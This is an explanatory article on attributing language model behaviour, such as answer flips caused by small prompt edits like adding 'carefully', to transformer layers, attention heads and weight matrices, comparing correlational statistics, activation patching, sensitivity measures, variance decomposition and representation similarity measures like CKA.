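# Attributing language model behaviour to layers and matrices with correlational and causal methods

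## What attributing behaviour to a component means

Attribution means tracing something a language model does back to the internal parts that produce it. A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The scores determine which token comes next. The model computes them through many layers of arithmetic that involve, in most models, billions of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect all of these numbers, but inspecting them doesn't show which ones matter for a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out which ones do.

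Suppose a model correctly answers B to a multiple-choice question. Someone then adds the word "carefully" to the instruction at the end of the prompt, and the model answers A. Which part of the model is responsible for the change?

The case is invented, but it is close to published examples. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines prompt sensitivity as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt, and uses prompt templates that append a harmless "carefully", "now" or "below" to the instruction. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real flip from an even smaller change. When asked which of four animals does not lay eggs, the model picked the correct option, B, but it switched to A when the heading "Answers" was changed to "ANSWERS".

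*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) studies models that give up correct answers when the prompt contains arguments against them. It starts from the intuition that something inside the model must have overridden the right answer, and that we can find where this happened. "Overridden" may be too strong for the "carefully" case, since the right answer may never have formed in the second run. Still, the two runs start from nearly the same text and end in different letters, so somewhere in the model a small difference became large enough to change the answer.

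### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. For each token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a running vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) that researchers call the residual stream. The vector begins as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and each layer then adds to it twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from an MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

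$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream after the attention heads of layer $k$ have added their output. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The model computes its next-token scores from the stream at the last position after the last layer. This stream is a sum of contributions, but each term is a function of the terms before it, so a part's share of the sum leaves out its effect on later terms.

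An attention head moves information between positions. It has four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$, the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$ each turn the stream at a position into a shorter vector: $q_t = W_Q h_t$, $k_s = W_K h_s$, $v_s = W_V h_s$. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, and converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

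$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the shorter vectors and the output matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to the size of the stream. Queries and keys settle where the head looks. Values and outputs settle what it carries over from there.

An MLP block works on each position separately. In its original form it has two matrices, but many current models use a gated version with three, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give in a form equivalent to

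$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

The up and gate matrices each map the vector to one with more entries. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The layer applies it to the gate matrix's output, then multiplies the result entry by entry ($\odot$) with the up matrix's output, so the gate controls how much of each entry passes through. The down matrix shrinks the product back to the size of the stream.

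The architecture alone narrows the search in the "carefully" example. As Liu and Chu explain, a mask inside the attention heads makes each position depend only on the text to its left. The added word comes after the question and the options, so the residual stream at every token before it is the same in both runs, in every layer. The runs differ only from "carefully" onward, and the tokens after it have also moved one position later. The word's own contribution can reach the last position, where the model computes its answer, only through attention heads, because nothing else in a transformer carries information from one position to another. That still leaves many heads to consider, and all the MLP blocks that process their output.

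The matrices consist of weights, which the model learns in training and which then stay the same for every prompt. Queries, attention patterns, head outputs and the stream are activations, the numbers that a part of the model produces for a particular input. From here on, a *component* is any part of the model to which a researcher might attribute behaviour: a layer, an attention head, an MLP block, a weight matrix, or a learned feature (a direction among the activations that corresponds to some concept).

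The weights are identical in the two runs, even though the answer changes. Saying that a query matrix is "responsible" for the change is therefore a claim about the activations it produces, or about what the model would do if the matrix were different.

### Observing and intervening

With a *correlational method* the researcher leaves the model alone. She runs it on many prompts, computes internal statistics (a variance, a norm, a distance between two states) from the activations or weights, and looks for the ones that go together with the behaviour. With a *causal method* she changes a component and measures what happens to the output. She can remove the component's contribution, which is ablation, or swap in the activation it had on another input, which is activation patching. Zhang and colleagues write the effect of such a change as

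$$\Delta F(o) = F\big(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})\big) - F(o)$$

$F$ is one number taken from the output (such as the score of the correct token), $o$ is the component's activation, and $\tilde{o}$ is the value the researcher forces on it. The model then computes everything that depends on $o$ using the new value. The *do* means that the researcher sets the value rather than observing it on a prompt that happens to produce it.

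The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who also ranked causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability research. For the running example, with an invented head and invented findings, the rungs look like this:

| Kind of claim | What the researcher needs | A sentence she could assert |
|---|---|---|
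| Association | Recordings from unaltered runs | Over these 500 prompts, the output of head 3 in layer 14 tends to be larger when the answer is wrong. |
| Intervention | Runs in which she sets the component's value | Over these 500 prompts, removing that head's output lowers the share of wrong answers. |
| Counterfactual | One observed run, and an account of what stays fixed when the component changes | On this prompt, the model would have answered B if that head's output had been what it is without "carefully". |

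Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, meaning that an outside observer can read it from the activations. It doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model uses the information there. If changing the activations changes the refusals, the researcher has shown an effect under the conditions she tried, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for a new kind of prompt.

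The top rung, counterfactuals, is more contentious. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional claims. Pearl's method for working out a counterfactual has three steps: infer the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second step. One could reply that a language model's scores, unlike the outcomes of a patient or an economy, follow from things the researcher already has, namely the prompt and the weights. For a claim about one activation vector on one prompt, there seem to be no hidden factors left to infer, so she can simply rerun the model and observe the result.

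That reply seems right but incomplete. Researchers seldom care about a vector for its own sake. They want to make claims such as that the model would have answered B had it not *read the word as a hint that the question was a trick*. Getting from the vector to such a claim requires an account of what the vector stands for, which rerunning the model can't provide, no matter how many times it is done.

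### Why observation misleads inside a network

A correlation between a component's activity and the model's answer is weak evidence that the component causes the answer, and it is especially weak in a transformer. Each layer takes as input the sum of the embeddings and all earlier layers' outputs. Once an early component responds to the word "carefully", every later component at that position receives its output through the residual stream, and most will respond in some way. Many components therefore vary with the answer, though perhaps only a few cause it to change.

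In causal inference, the early change is called a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together even if neither affects the other. Joshi and colleagues describe this case for refusal: an earlier layer may encode some other concept that causes both the activations under study and the refusal, and observation alone cannot distinguish this from a case in which the activations cause the refusal.

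A made-up example shows how serious the problem can be. Let $w$ be 1 if the prompt contains "carefully" and 0 if not. An early head produces $e = w$, and two later components respond to it, with $b = 5e$ and $c = 2e$. The output measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct token minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one. In this example it equals $3 - 2c$. Without the word, the logit difference is 3 and the model answers correctly. With the word, it is −1 and the model answers incorrectly.

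Over any mixed set of such prompts, $b$ and $c$ both correlate perfectly with the output, and $b$ changes more than twice as much as $c$. A researcher who ranked components by how much they change would put $b$ first. Yet forcing $b$ to zero has no effect, because the output does not depend on it. Forcing either $c$ or $e$ to zero brings the logit difference back to 3, so these two components carry the effect, one upstream of the other. Real networks have noise and far more components, which makes perfect correlations rare but doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues mention a further variant, in which a later layer cancels out a large activation before it can affect the output.

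Correlational methods can also miss a component that the model needs. A component that produces the same activation on every prompt correlates with nothing, even though the model might be unable to answer any question without it.

A researcher who compares a prompt with and without an added word has intervened on the input. The comparison can therefore show that the word changed the activation of a given head and that it changed the answer. To find out whether the change in the head led to the change in the answer, she has to intervene on the head.

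### Necessity and sufficiency

Even when an intervention on a component has an effect, calling the component "responsible" for a behaviour can mean two things. The component is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without its normal contribution, and *sufficient* if its contribution is enough to produce the behaviour.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) tests necessity and sufficiency by patching in opposite directions. The test for necessity starts from the run without "carefully", where the model is right, and inserts one component's activation from the run with it. If the right answer disappears, the component's original activation was necessary to maintain it. The test for sufficiency starts from the run with "carefully" and restores one activation from the run without it. If the right answer comes back, that activation is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give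 different results. In the guide's toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using the embeddings of the two words, an attention head in the first layer and a single neuron in the next. Corrupting any of these breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. Only the neuron is sufficient, because it comes last in the chain and restoring its output makes up for any earlier corruption. Restoring the head still leaves the neuron with part of its input missing.

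"Sufficient to restore" is a fairly modest property, because the rest of the network keeps running and contributes as usual. Barez and colleagues describe work that looks for the smallest set of components sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. Read strictly, this requires the set to reproduce the behaviour with everything outside it switched off. A single component could easily pass the first test and fail the second, so the meaning of "sufficient" in a paper depends on which test the researchers ran.

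A component can be necessary for answering without explaining why adding the word "carefully" flips the answer. If the model needs an MLP block for any sensible output, ablating that block will change the answer whether or not the prompt contains "carefully". A claim about sensitivity to the word has to explain the *difference* between the two runs, so the intervention must test how the component affects that difference.

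*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that both properties hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested. If several components can do the same work, removing one may change little even though the model was using it. A patch can also change the answer through a pathway that was dormant before the patch, which leads to a wrong explanation even though the experiment succeeded.

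### The order of work

Intervention gives much better evidence than correlation, but researchers still use correlations, mostly because they take less computation. Each intervention needs its own pass through the model, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of components. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks. Testing each of them once on 500 prompts takes 528,000 passes, and testing pairs of components or individual weight matrices would take more. Internal statistics for all the components can be collected from 500 ordinary passes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend such statistics, for example the size of an activation, as a first-pass screen.

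Researchers therefore tend to start by measuring sensitivity, which is how much their chosen measure of the output changes when they change the input in a stated way. Without a reliable difference, there is nothing to attribute. They then screen the components with statistics that take little compute and intervene on the top candidates. Next they check the effects against controls, such as the same intervention on randomly chosen components, because some components in a network this size will look important by chance. Finally, they test the finding on inputs that they didn't use for selection. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a similar sequence for learned features, but one that begins with writing down, before looking at any activations, what would count as detecting the feature and what would count as mere correlation. With thousands of components to choose from, researchers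 who set their criteria afterwards will nearly always find something that meets them.

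## Measuring how far an input change moves the output

Before attributing a model's sensitivity to particular components, a researcher needs to measure it. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and measured the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. Over 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B.

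Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran models on 12 prompt templates and scored the multiple-choice answers in two ways. The first method took the option the model gave the highest likelihood. In the second, another language model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 with the first method and 0.005 with the second. A researcher trying to explain the 0.28 might find components that determine how the model phrases its answer, and learn little about how it chooses one.

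### Measures for a single edit

Let $x$ be the original prompt and $x'$ the edited one. The model gives each token $k$ a raw score, or logit, $z_k$, and converts the logits into probabilities $\pi(k \mid x)$. Let $y$ be the correct token, $w$ a chosen wrong token, and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Answer flips | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x'_i)]$ |
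| Change in accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(Y(x'_i) - Y(x_i)\big)$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one |
| Change in log-probability | $\log \pi(y \mid x') - \log \pi(y \mid x)$ |
| Change in logit difference | $\big(z_y(x') - z_w(x')\big) - \big(z_y(x) - z_w(x)\big)$ |
| Negative log-likelihood of a reference text $r$ | $-\sum_t \log \pi(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$, computed for $x$ and $x'$ and then compared |
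| Edit distance between generated texts $a$ and $b$ | $D_{i,j} = \min\{D_{i-1,j}+1,\; D_{i,j-1}+1,\; D_{i-1,j-1}+\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_j]\}$, with $D_{i,0}=i$ and $D_{0,j}=j$ |

The last two measures suit longer outputs. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, regardless of meaning. "The answer is B" is one word substitution away from "The answer is C" but three word deletions away from "B". Negative log-likelihood avoids comparing two different texts by scoring the same reference text after both prompts. It can still rise when the model only shifts probability to another wording of the same answer.

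For single-token answers, the main choice is between counting flips and using a continuous measure. A user would notice a flip, but counting flips misses every change too small to switch the answer. Accuracy misses even more, since a flip from right to wrong cancels one from wrong to right.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the logit difference for exploratory work. Apart from layer normalisation, this difference is a linear function of the final residual stream, so the direct contributions of the components add up. Probabilities aren't linear in this way, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log-probabilities change little near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 extra logits but changes its log-probability by only 0.01.

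In an invented example, a model answers two questions, each with two options. Its logit difference is 0.4 on the first question and 6 on the second, so it gets both right. One edit adds "carefully" to the prompt, and another adds a line telling the model to answer as a pirate.

| | "Carefully" | Pirate line |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference on question 1 (0.4 before) | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Logit difference on question 2 (6 before) | 5.5 | 3 |
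| Answers flipped | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Mean fall in log-probability | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Mean fall in logit difference | 0.5 | 1.55 |

The model is more sensitive to "carefully" when sensitivity is measured by flips or log-probability. Measured by logit difference, it is three times as sensitive to the pirate line as to "carefully", because the pirate line halved a logit difference that was large to begin with. A search for the responsible components would therefore start from a different prompt depending on the measure.

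The choice of measure can also change which components or positions look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patching experiments on the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL, an older model. The ratio expressing the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 when effects were measured by probability and 1.22 when they were measured by logit difference.

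Logit difference can also mislead. It can rise just because the wrong token's logit falls, so an intervention that damages the model and evens out its logits can look like a recovery. To catch this, researchers can check the two logits separately or use a second measure. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses additional measures. It checks whether the correct option has the highest logit of the four after patching, and compares the change in that logit with the change in the average over all options.

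### Sensitivity over many prompt variants

A model's overall accuracy can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates. For 14% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, although its overall accuracy barely changed.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, designed PromptSensiScore to capture this. It compares the variants of each question with one another before averaging over questions:

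$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k} |Y_i(p_j) - Y_i(p_k)|}{\binom{n}{2}}, \qquad \mathrm{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

Here $Y_i(p_j)$ is the correctness of the answer to question $i$ under variant $p_j$, and $n$ is the number of variants. $S_i$ is the chance that the model answers the question correctly under exactly one of two variants picked at random.

Zhuo and colleagues used 12 variants, which give 66 pairs. If the model answers a question correctly under 11 of the variants, 11 pairs disagree and $S_i$ is 0.17. Its maximum is 36/66, or 0.55, when the model is right under six variants and wrong under the other six. They regard a model with a score below 0.1 as highly robust, which is fairly lenient. A model that failed on exactly one variant for 60% of the questions, and on none for the rest, would score 0.1.

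When $Y$ is correctness, the score also misses a change from one wrong answer to another. Output consistency, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer under every template, does reflect such changes. Qin and colleagues use it as a traditional measure to compare with their own metric. It is stricter, but it treats a question the same way whether one of 12 templates produces a different answer or six do.

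### Comparing an edit with harmless edits

Suppose a researcher changes the patients in a set of medical questions from men to women, and the model changes its diagnosis in 15% of cases. The model may be responding to gender, or it might have reacted this way to almost any change in wording.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compared the effects of swapping gender and paraphrasing on 919 diagnosis questions for which gender should not matter. In one version of each question, they swapped all gendered terms. In another, a language model paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the gender swap flipped 14.9% of answers and the paraphrase 14.1%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.27). In a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.038), so the swap had an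 effect beyond that of the paraphrase, but only of about 1.4 percentage points.

A paraphrase of this kind is a benign perturbation, an edit that should not change the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of paraphrased tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A baseline that edits too little therefore makes the targeted edit's effect look larger than it is, and one that edits too much can hide a real effect.

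They then revisited an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Four edits, three yes/no questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests on 100 patient descriptions. After correction for multiple testing, only five were significant, all for exclamations and other colourful language in the smaller model. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect larger than the variation between repeated runs of the original prompt, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than that of paraphrasing, so repeated runs alone would have been too weak a control.

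Large effects still show up against this demanding baseline. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the gender swap flipped 87% of answers in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. Small effects are harder to detect, because a paraphrase of a medical text may alter its meaning slightly, which inflates the baseline, and because 100 descriptions are not many. A null result here means that the researchers could not distinguish the edit's effect from a paraphrase's, so the model may still respond to gender.

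The choice of measure affects what such a comparison can detect. Yang and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full probability distributions over the answer options, $P$ before the edit and $Q$ after it:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M), \quad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q), \quad \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

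In their simulations, it reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates mostly missed, but it has no sign. To find the direction of an effect, they had a model label short biographies as a professor's or a nurse's and fitted the regression $\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$. $\Delta_i$ is the change in the logit difference in favour of "professor", and $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. For Qwen3-32B, $\beta$ was about −0.5, a clear bias. Yet the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because the logit differences had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 and a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

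The benign baseline indicates whether there is a gender-specific effect to attribute. If the gender swap and the paraphrase move the output equally far, a component that carries the effect of the swap may respond to edits in general rather than to gender.

### Dividing the variance between template and question

With many templates and many questions, a researcher can ask which of the two accounts for more of the variation in the output. Liu and Chu did this with a regression that predicts the logit of the next token from the template $i$ and the question $j$, which one can write as

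$$z_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is the shift that template $i$ causes on every question, and $\beta_j$ is the shift that question $j$ causes under every template. An analysis of variance then splits the total squared deviation from the mean into a part for templates, a part for questions and a remainder. Each part divided by the total is that factor's share of the variance, written $\eta^2$.

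The tests covered 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, with 12 templates and 500 questions from each dataset. The template explained more than the question in every model except GPT2-small and GPT2-medium.

This result is surprising, since one would hope that a model's output depends mainly on what the user asks. But it concerns logits, and a large template share doesn't imply that answers change. For example, two questions might have logit differences of 4 and 2 under one template and 1 and −1 under another. The template then accounts for 9/13 of the variance, or 69%, and the answer with the negative difference is wrong. Adding 5 to all four differences leaves the template's share at 69% but makes every answer correct.

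The templates may also explain part of the result. Some of the 12 end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where the most natural next token may not be an option letter. And a raw logit has no fixed zero point, so a template that raises every token's logit by the same amount increases the template's share without changing any probability.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, divide the variance of correctness instead:

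$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{question}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt}}$$

$D$ stands for the question and $P$ for the prompt variant, such as a paraphrase or a version with typos or extra spaces. The prompt term accounted for roughly half the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits, because each prompt ran only once and some of the variation may come from randomness in the model's output.

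The two "prompt shares" measure different things. Liu and Chu's template term contains only shifts common to all questions, so if a template helps on one question and hurts on another, that effect goes into the remainder. The Brittlebench formula counts the same effect as prompt variance, along with everything else that varies within a question. PromptSensiScore is a rescaled version of this Brittlebench term, equal to $2n/(n-1)$ times it for $n$ variants. The Brittlebench term is more useful for explaining why a particular answer flips.

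### Variance that chance explains

A high share of explained variance can mean very little when there are few prompts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that instruct a model to grade other models' answers, each written in five wordings with the same meaning. They asked whether features of the wording, such as the grader's assigned role or the choice of verb, explained how well different models' grades agreed (measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). Five features explained between 26% and 48% of the variance.

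They then shuffled the feature labels among the wordings 10,000 times, keeping the task, the graded answers and the models fixed. Random groupings explained 26% to 48% on average, the same as the real features did.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If one sorts $n$ prompts into $k$ groups at random, the expected share of variance between groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta^2] = \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

For five wordings, this is 25% with two groups and 50% with three. One other feature, the strictness of the required output format, did do better than the shuffled labels. Kappa rose by 0.076 for each step in strictness (p = 0.0007 after correction). With the other features held fixed, the slope fell to 0.031 and was no longer significant.

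The formula also applies to Liu and Chu's result. Twelve templates and 500 questions give 6,000 combinations, so random template labels would explain about 11/5,999 of the variance, or 0.2%. Chance of this kind can't account for a template share larger than that of the questions. Chance becomes a problem again when asking *which property* of the templates matters, because there are only 12 templates. A random split of them into two groups explains 9% of the variance between templates on average, however many questions are added. Searching through hundreds of layers and heads makes the problem worse.

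### Keeping the tokens aligned

All these measures need only the model's output. Comparing activations inside the model also calls for an edit that keeps the prompts aligned, so that position 20 in one corresponds to position 20 in the other. Adding a word such as "carefully" earlier in one prompt breaks this alignment, so subtracting the activations at position 20 compares two different words. Realigning the words helps only partly, because the model also uses information about position, and a word's activations can change just because it comes later.

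Inserting a word misaligns the tokens of the two prompts, and replacing a word can too, since a synonym may have two tokens where the original had one. Typos often have this effect because they cause a familiar word to be split into several tokens. Liu and Chu therefore distinguish edits that replace one token with another from edits that misalign the prompts. It is unclear from their results whether misalignment by itself moves the model's hidden states further, because their main text and appendix report opposite orderings.

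The cleanest solution is to choose edits that keep the token count the same. When that is impossible, the researcher can compare only positions that have a clear counterpart, especially the last one.

For the "carefully" example, she could compare "Answer carefully" with "Answer now" instead of with "Answer" alone. If the tokeniser has a single token for each word, the two prompts line up token by token, and the harmless edit also serves as the baseline. This narrows the question, though, because any effect the two words share, such as the effect of adding a word at all, drops out of the comparison.

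## Finding the layers whose states change

Once a researcher has two aligned prompts that reliably produce different outputs, she can record the residual stream in both runs and look for the layers where the streams diverge. For "Answer carefully" and "Answer now", she would store the state (the vector in the stream) at each token after every layer, then compute one number per layer for how much the states differ between the two runs.

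### Comparing two sets of states

The simplest statistic is the distance $\|\Delta h\| = \|h' - h\|$, the length of the difference between a token's two states. A distance of 10 may be large in layer 2 and small in layer 30, because every layer adds to the stream and the vectors tend to get longer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, correct for this. They gave six models the same texts or images under two instructions, such as asking for a story's topic or for its emotion. They stacked the last-token states into matrices $X_A$ and $X_B$, one row per text or image, and computed

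$$\frac{\|X_B - X_A\|_F^2}{\|X_A\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The ratio rose from between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ in early layers to between $10^{-1}$ and 1 at the top, so the growth isn't only a matter of longer vectors.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two sets of states as wholes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), introduced it for comparing neural networks, after showing that an older family of measures fails when the states have more dimensions than there are data points. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the states before and after the edit, with one row per token, and subtract each column's mean from that column. Then

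$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The numerator multiplies the dot product of two tokens' states before the edit by their dot product after it, and sums the results over all pairs of tokens. CKA is 1 when both runs have the same pattern of similarities between tokens, up to overall scale, and falls towards 0 as the patterns diverge.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a cloud of states spreads out locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even if it lies curled up in a three-dimensional room. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, estimate it from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each of $N$ states and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the same run:

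$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln(r_2^i / r_1^i)}$$

In a cloud with many dimensions, the two neighbours are almost equally far away. If the second is typically 10% further than the first, the estimate is a little over 10.

Four invented token states, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), show what each statistic can miss.

| What the edit does to the states | Mean distance moved | CKA | Dimension of the cloud |
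|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts all four by 10 in one direction | 10 | 1 | 2, as before |
| Rotates all four by 90° around the centre | 1.41 | 1 | 2, as before |
| Swaps the first token's state with the third's | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2, as before |
| Sets the second coordinate to zero | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

The distance is smallest for the last edit, the only one that destroys information. CKA doesn't respond to the shift or the rotation, and intrinsic dimension responds only to the loss of a coordinate. Yet shifts and rotations can matter a great deal in a language model, because the weights of the later layers don't shift or rotate with the states.

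Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results suggest that this is a practical problem. A shift that was the same for every text or image explained the largest share of the change in states between two instructions. When they ran a model under one instruction and added the shift to the last token's state at a single layer, the answers moved towards those for the other instruction, although CKA computed over the same texts would have stayed at 1.

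CKA also depends on noise and on the number of tokens. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper limit of about $\sqrt{k/P}$ on CKA when strong, irrelevant noise covers one of two otherwise identical sets of states, where $k$ is the number of directions in which the states vary and $P$ is the number of data points. With 5 directions and 500 points, the limit is 0.1. With 9 directions and 10 points it is 0.95, so a high value can mean very little when there are few tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports the same problem in practice. Ordinary CKA rose when the researchers added noise or shuffled the correspondence between items, but a debiased version did not.

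A few directions with very high variance can also dominate the result, as *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023), Davari and colleagues altered networks' states so that CKA changed while the networks' behaviour stayed much the same. Switching to another statistic may not help much. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a benchmark that compared more than 20 similarity measures with differences in models' behaviour, and none was consistently the best.

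Chan and colleagues measured these statistics on 300 Wikipedia passages that they corrupted in six ways, including random characters, typos, random tokens and shuffled tokens. With 30% of the text corrupted, random characters changed GPT-2's generated text most, but random tokens worsened its predictions more, with a negative log-likelihood of 8.6 against 7.2 for random characters. CKA was lowest for random characters and typos. Intrinsic dimension rose most for random tokens and fell in early layers for random characters and typos.

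The low CKA values are hard to interpret, because wrong characters also misalign the tokens. Chan and colleagues cut every passage to 128 tokens, which makes the matrices equal in size but doesn't realign the tokens. One of their comparisons avoids this problem. They used an algorithm to find replacement tokens that hurt the model's predictions, and compared these with random tokens at the same positions. The chosen tokens gave a higher negative log-likelihood (11.0 against 8.5), and this greater damage to the output did come with a lower CKA and a larger rise in intrinsic dimension.

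### From a state difference to a bound on the output

Liu and Chu connect the distance between states to the answer with a first-order expansion. Let $f(h) = \log \pi(y \mid h)$ be the log-probability of the correct token $y$, as a function of the state $h$ at some layer. The remaining layers compute $f$. For two prompts with states $h_0$ and $h_1 = h_0 + \Delta h$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(h_1) - f(h_0) = \nabla f(h_0)^\top \Delta h + O(\|\Delta h\|^2)$$

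The gradient $\nabla f(h_0)$ holds the slope of the log-probability along each dimension of the state. If $\Delta h$ is small, one can drop the last term. Writing $\theta$ for the angle between the gradient and the state difference,

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx \|\nabla f(h_0)\|\,\|\Delta h\|\cos\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |\Delta \log \pi| \lesssim \|\nabla f(h_0)\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

The inequality holds because a cosine never exceeds 1 in size. It is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it throws away the angle.

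If the gradient and the state difference point in random directions in 2,500 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.02, and the bound is about 50 times larger than the change itself. A layer with a large bound can therefore have little effect on the answer. For example, suppose the gradient is (0.1, 0) in two layers, and the state difference is (0, 70) in the first and (5, 0) in the second. The bounds are 7 and 0.5, but to first order the first state difference doesn't change the answer's log-probability, while the second changes it by 0.5.

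Comparing the bound across layers is also less informative than it seems. The difference in log-probability between the two prompts is the same whichever layer the researcher chooses for the expansion, so if the bound grows from layer to layer, it has become looser.

### State differences that grow with depth

Liu and Chu computed the gradient norm and the state distance in every layer of 11 models: three each from Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5, and two from Llama3.2. They used four multiple-choice datasets and the same 12 templates as in their analysis of variance. In Llama3.2-3B, on ARC-Challenge, the distance grew with depth from almost 0 to about 70. The gradient norm was larger in early layers than in late ones, but the product of the norm and the distance still rose with depth, as it did in the other models.

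In some Pythia and GPT-2 models, the distance dropped suddenly at certain layers while the gradient jumped. A layer that rescales the residual stream would have this effect, since halving every state halves the distances and doubles the gradient. Their product stays the same, so it is a better statistic than the raw distance, though it is a poor guide to causes.

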